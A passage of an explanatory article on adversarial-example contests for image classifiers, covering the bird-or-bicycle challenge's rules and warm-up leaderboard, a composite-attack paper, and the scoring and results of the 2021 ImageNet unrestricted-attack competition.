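2. On day 40, a Wednesday, an attacker uses the classifier's gradient to guide a diffusion model and gets a picture of a bicycle leaning against a hedge. The classifier answers "bird".
3. On Friday, the organisers publish the picture. Three taskers all answer that it definitely shows a bicycle and no bird, and that nothing covers the bicycle.
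4. The defender appeals, arguing that leaves hide part of the back wheel. The board asks two more taskers, who side with the first three.
5. The defence is broken and the attacker collects the small prize. Every later entry must either label this bicycle correctly or abstain on it.

The defence would have stayed in the contest if the classifier had abstained, or if one of the first three taskers had been unsure, since the picture would then have been invalid.

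Appeals matter because attackers get many tries. A single team could send 900 images in 90 days. If they were all unclear pictures that the classifier labeled "wrongly", and each had the 0.8% chance of acceptance calculated above, about seven would get through. The board can overrule the taskers. Before it awards the large prize, it also examines every submitted image to make sure the taskers didn't reject any valid ones.

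A model that survived for 90 days could still make errors that nobody had found. Its survival would be stronger evidence if people had tried hard to find them, so it makes sense that the rules set aside the other half of the prize pool for attackers. The contest also produces no success rate, because a single error ends the test.

### Abstaining on anything unusual

These rules seem to reward a defender for abstaining on any unusual image. A classifier that answers only when an image closely resembles the photographs in OpenImages might still answer on 85% of the eligibility set, and it could win without getting any better at recognising a strangely lit bird.

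Brown and colleagues largely accept this. Their rules allow a model to abstain on every adversarial input, using any mechanism the defender chooses, because the goal is to have no confident mistakes. They give the example of a home assistant that can ask the user when it is unsure whether it heard a request to text something sensitive to an odd recipient.

The organisers want to prevent a model that recognises the eligibility images and abstains on everything else. A team might try to build one by submitting many versions and noting which ones pass. The rules guard against this by keeping the images private and letting the organisers run additional tests. As a precedent, the paper cites a 2015 news report about a Baidu team barred from an AI competition.

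That reply addresses memorisation, but a defence that really detects unusual pictures would still pass any additional test made of ordinary photographs. Whether relying on such a detector is a flaw depends on what the classifier is for. A content filter can send unusual uploads to a human reviewer, but a self-driving car can't stop whenever a cyclist looks unusual.

Another contest from the same year took the opposite approach. Under the rules in AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*, any legitimate input that a model fails to classify counts as an adversarial example. That removes the incentive to abstain, but it also penalizes a model for abstaining when it is uncertain. A tester who allows abstaining needs to measure how often the classifier abstains on unguided images from the attacker's generator, the same control that detectors need.

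### The warm-up

Before opening the contest, the organisers wanted to see defences beat a fixed set of attacks. None of these attacks used a generative model. All of them altered existing images:

- SPSA (1,000 images) changes pixels within a max-norm limit, estimating the gradient from the model's outputs.
- The spatial attack (1,000 images) tries a grid of rotations and shifts and keeps whatever fools the model.
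- The boundary attack (100 images) walks along the model's decision boundary to find a small change in Euclidean distance, using only the model's decisions.

The first version of the leaderboard, on the repository page *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, had a column for each of these and one for clean images. The organisers later added a column for common corruptions, such as fog. These are the later results for birds and bicycles, as percentages classified correctly:

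| Defence | Date | Clean | Corruptions | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on ImageNet (baseline) | Sept 2018 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| ResNet trained on extra bird and bicycle images (baseline) | Oct 2018 | 98.8 | 74.6 | 49.5 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| TRADESv2 | Jan 2019 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | Dec 2019 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

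All the figures are accuracies at 80% coverage, where coverage is the share of images that the model answers. A model can therefore score 100% without labelling every image correctly. Google Brain supplied both baselines. Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li entered TRADESv2, and Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato entered LLR_ADV_TRAIN, which combines adversarial training with a penalty that keeps the loss close to linear around each training image.

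The ImageNet baseline performs well on fog and rotation but fails almost completely against the two pixel attacks. Within about 15 months, the best entry had a perfect score in every column.

The organisers had warned that beating fixed attacks might mean very little. To show this, they wrote a "defence" that adds random noise to the image and reports 100% confidence in whichever class scores highest. The noise keeps shifting the decision boundary slightly, so the boundary attack can't follow it. The all-or-nothing output defeats SPSA because small changes to the image usually leave the output unchanged, making the estimated gradient zero. Neither trick makes the classifier better at recognising images, and an attacker with the code could remove both. AIcrowd's rules would have excluded the noise because they require classifiers to make deterministic decisions.

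*Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) showed that the two leading entries had a similar weakness. The paper used only the kinds of attack that the defences had already faced (17 corruptions, the spatial attack and SPSA), but applied them in sequence, each starting from the previous one's output. With eight strengths and eight step counts for each attack, there are about two billion possible sequences of three, so the paper used a genetic algorithm to find a good one.

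The search used 1,000 training images, and the test used 250 others. Both defences had scored nearly 100% against the single attacks but fell to around zero against the sequences. Mao and colleagues conclude that the defences had badly overfitted to single attacks.

They don't describe a label check, which matters more than usual here because they placed no limit on the total change. The best sequence they found against a CIFAR-10 classifier applies full-strength fog twice and then SPSA, after which some birds may no longer be obvious to three taskers. Still, unclear images seem unlikely to explain a fall from nearly 100% to zero, since almost every image would have to be unclear. The perfect scores are weak evidence of how these classifiers would have done in the contest.

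### Whether the contest opened

After the December 2019 entry, the organisers wrote that its creators had claimed to solve the warm-up. The organisers said they were verifying the result with their advisory board and preparing to launch the full contest. A copy of the page stored in May 2024 still had both that notice and the statement that the contest phase would begin once someone had conclusively solved the warm-up.

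The page lists no staked defence, attacker's image or prize winner. The contest phase most likely never opened, although an abandoned web page isn't proof of that. The page also gives no reason why the organisers stopped. Mao and colleagues' result would have been a good reason to doubt that the warm-up was solved, but nothing on the page connects that result to the contest.

### The 2021 ImageNet competition

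Several members of Mao's team later helped organise a competition that did run. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) reports 3,007 submissions from around a hundred teams. This competition ranked attacks, whereas the bird-or-bicycle contest was meant to find a good defence.

The organisers chose 15,000 ImageNet photographs that the target models classified correctly, 15 for each class, and split them evenly between three stages. In the first two stages, teams altered the photographs and submitted the results. The targets were three large networks in the first stage and three stronger ones in the second, which lasted only seven days. In the last stage, 20 teams submitted their code, the organisers ran it on 5,000 unseen photographs, and people scored the resulting images.

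An automated score decided the early stages:

$$100 \times \text{ASR} \times \sqrt{1 - \frac{\min(\text{FID},\, 200)}{200}} \times \sqrt{1 - 2(d - 0.2)}.$$

ASR is the attack success rate as a fraction, and $d$ is the LPIPS distance from the original photograph, clipped to the range 0.2 to 0.7. An attack that fools the targets 80% of the time with an FID of 50 and an LPIPS of 0.3 scores $80 \times 0.866 \times 0.894 \approx 62$.

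The LPIPS term was meant to stop teams from submitting unrelated pictures found online, but it also excludes images generated from scratch. If the LPIPS is 0.7 or more, the last factor is zero and so is the score, no matter how clear the picture is or how wrong the classifier is. The competition was unrestricted only in that it set no fixed limit on pixel changes.

In the final, five people compared each successful image with its original. If a majority judged that the meaning had changed, the image scored zero. Otherwise, its score was their average quality rating divided by 5, so a perfect attack would have earned 5,000 points. The paper numbers the quality levels from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst, which would give worse images higher scores. The winning team treats 5 as the maximum, so the raters presumably reversed the scale.

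| Team | Fooled, stage 2 (%) | Automated score, stage 2 | Fooled, final (%) | Average quality, final | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 82.8 | 74.9 | 77.5 | 2.85 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 76.0 | 57.3 | – | – | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 76.6 | 63.3 | – | – | 1,861 |
| Advers | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.5 | 1.90 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 80.0 | 56.4 | 78.4 | 2.30 | 1,805 |

AdvRandom's final success rate and the last two quality averages are calculated from the other published figures. In those averages, an image whose meaning changed counts as zero. Three teams report final scores about five times the official ones, such as 10,567.8 for GoodAdv, evidently because they did not divide by 5.

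The winner earned only 44% of the possible points. Advers fooled the target far more often than AdvRandom in the final but came fourth because people disliked its pictures. GoodAdv had the second-lowest automated score of the five in stage 2 but came second when people did the scoring. Teams may have changed their methods in between, but the result fits other evidence that automated scores predict viewers' opinions poorly.

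None of the five methods uses a generative model, and four of them add pixel noise designed to transfer from surrogate networks. AdvRandom made its noise against eight networks and tested it on eight others. It started with a limit of 4/255 and raised it, to 64/255 if necessary, until the second group gave the true class a probability below 1%. Most images therefore got no more noise than they seemed to need. Advers allowed up to 32/255 on every image, which probably explains its low quality rating. GoodAdv, the fifth method, changed the strength of different spatial frequencies, mostly the fine detail that people notice least, and treated all three colour channels alike to avoid visible colour shifts.

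In some ways this competition counted successes better than most papers on generated images do. Failed attacks stayed in the total, the targets had classified every original correctly, and people checked every success. But the judges saw the original beside each altered picture, so they may have recognised objects they would have missed in the altered picture alone.

The scoring also led the Advers team to settle on pixel noise, which got a higher automated score than the many other methods it tried in the first stage. To encourage attacks on generated images, a competition would have to drop the comparison with an original and ask people what each picture shows, as under the bird-or-bicycle rules.
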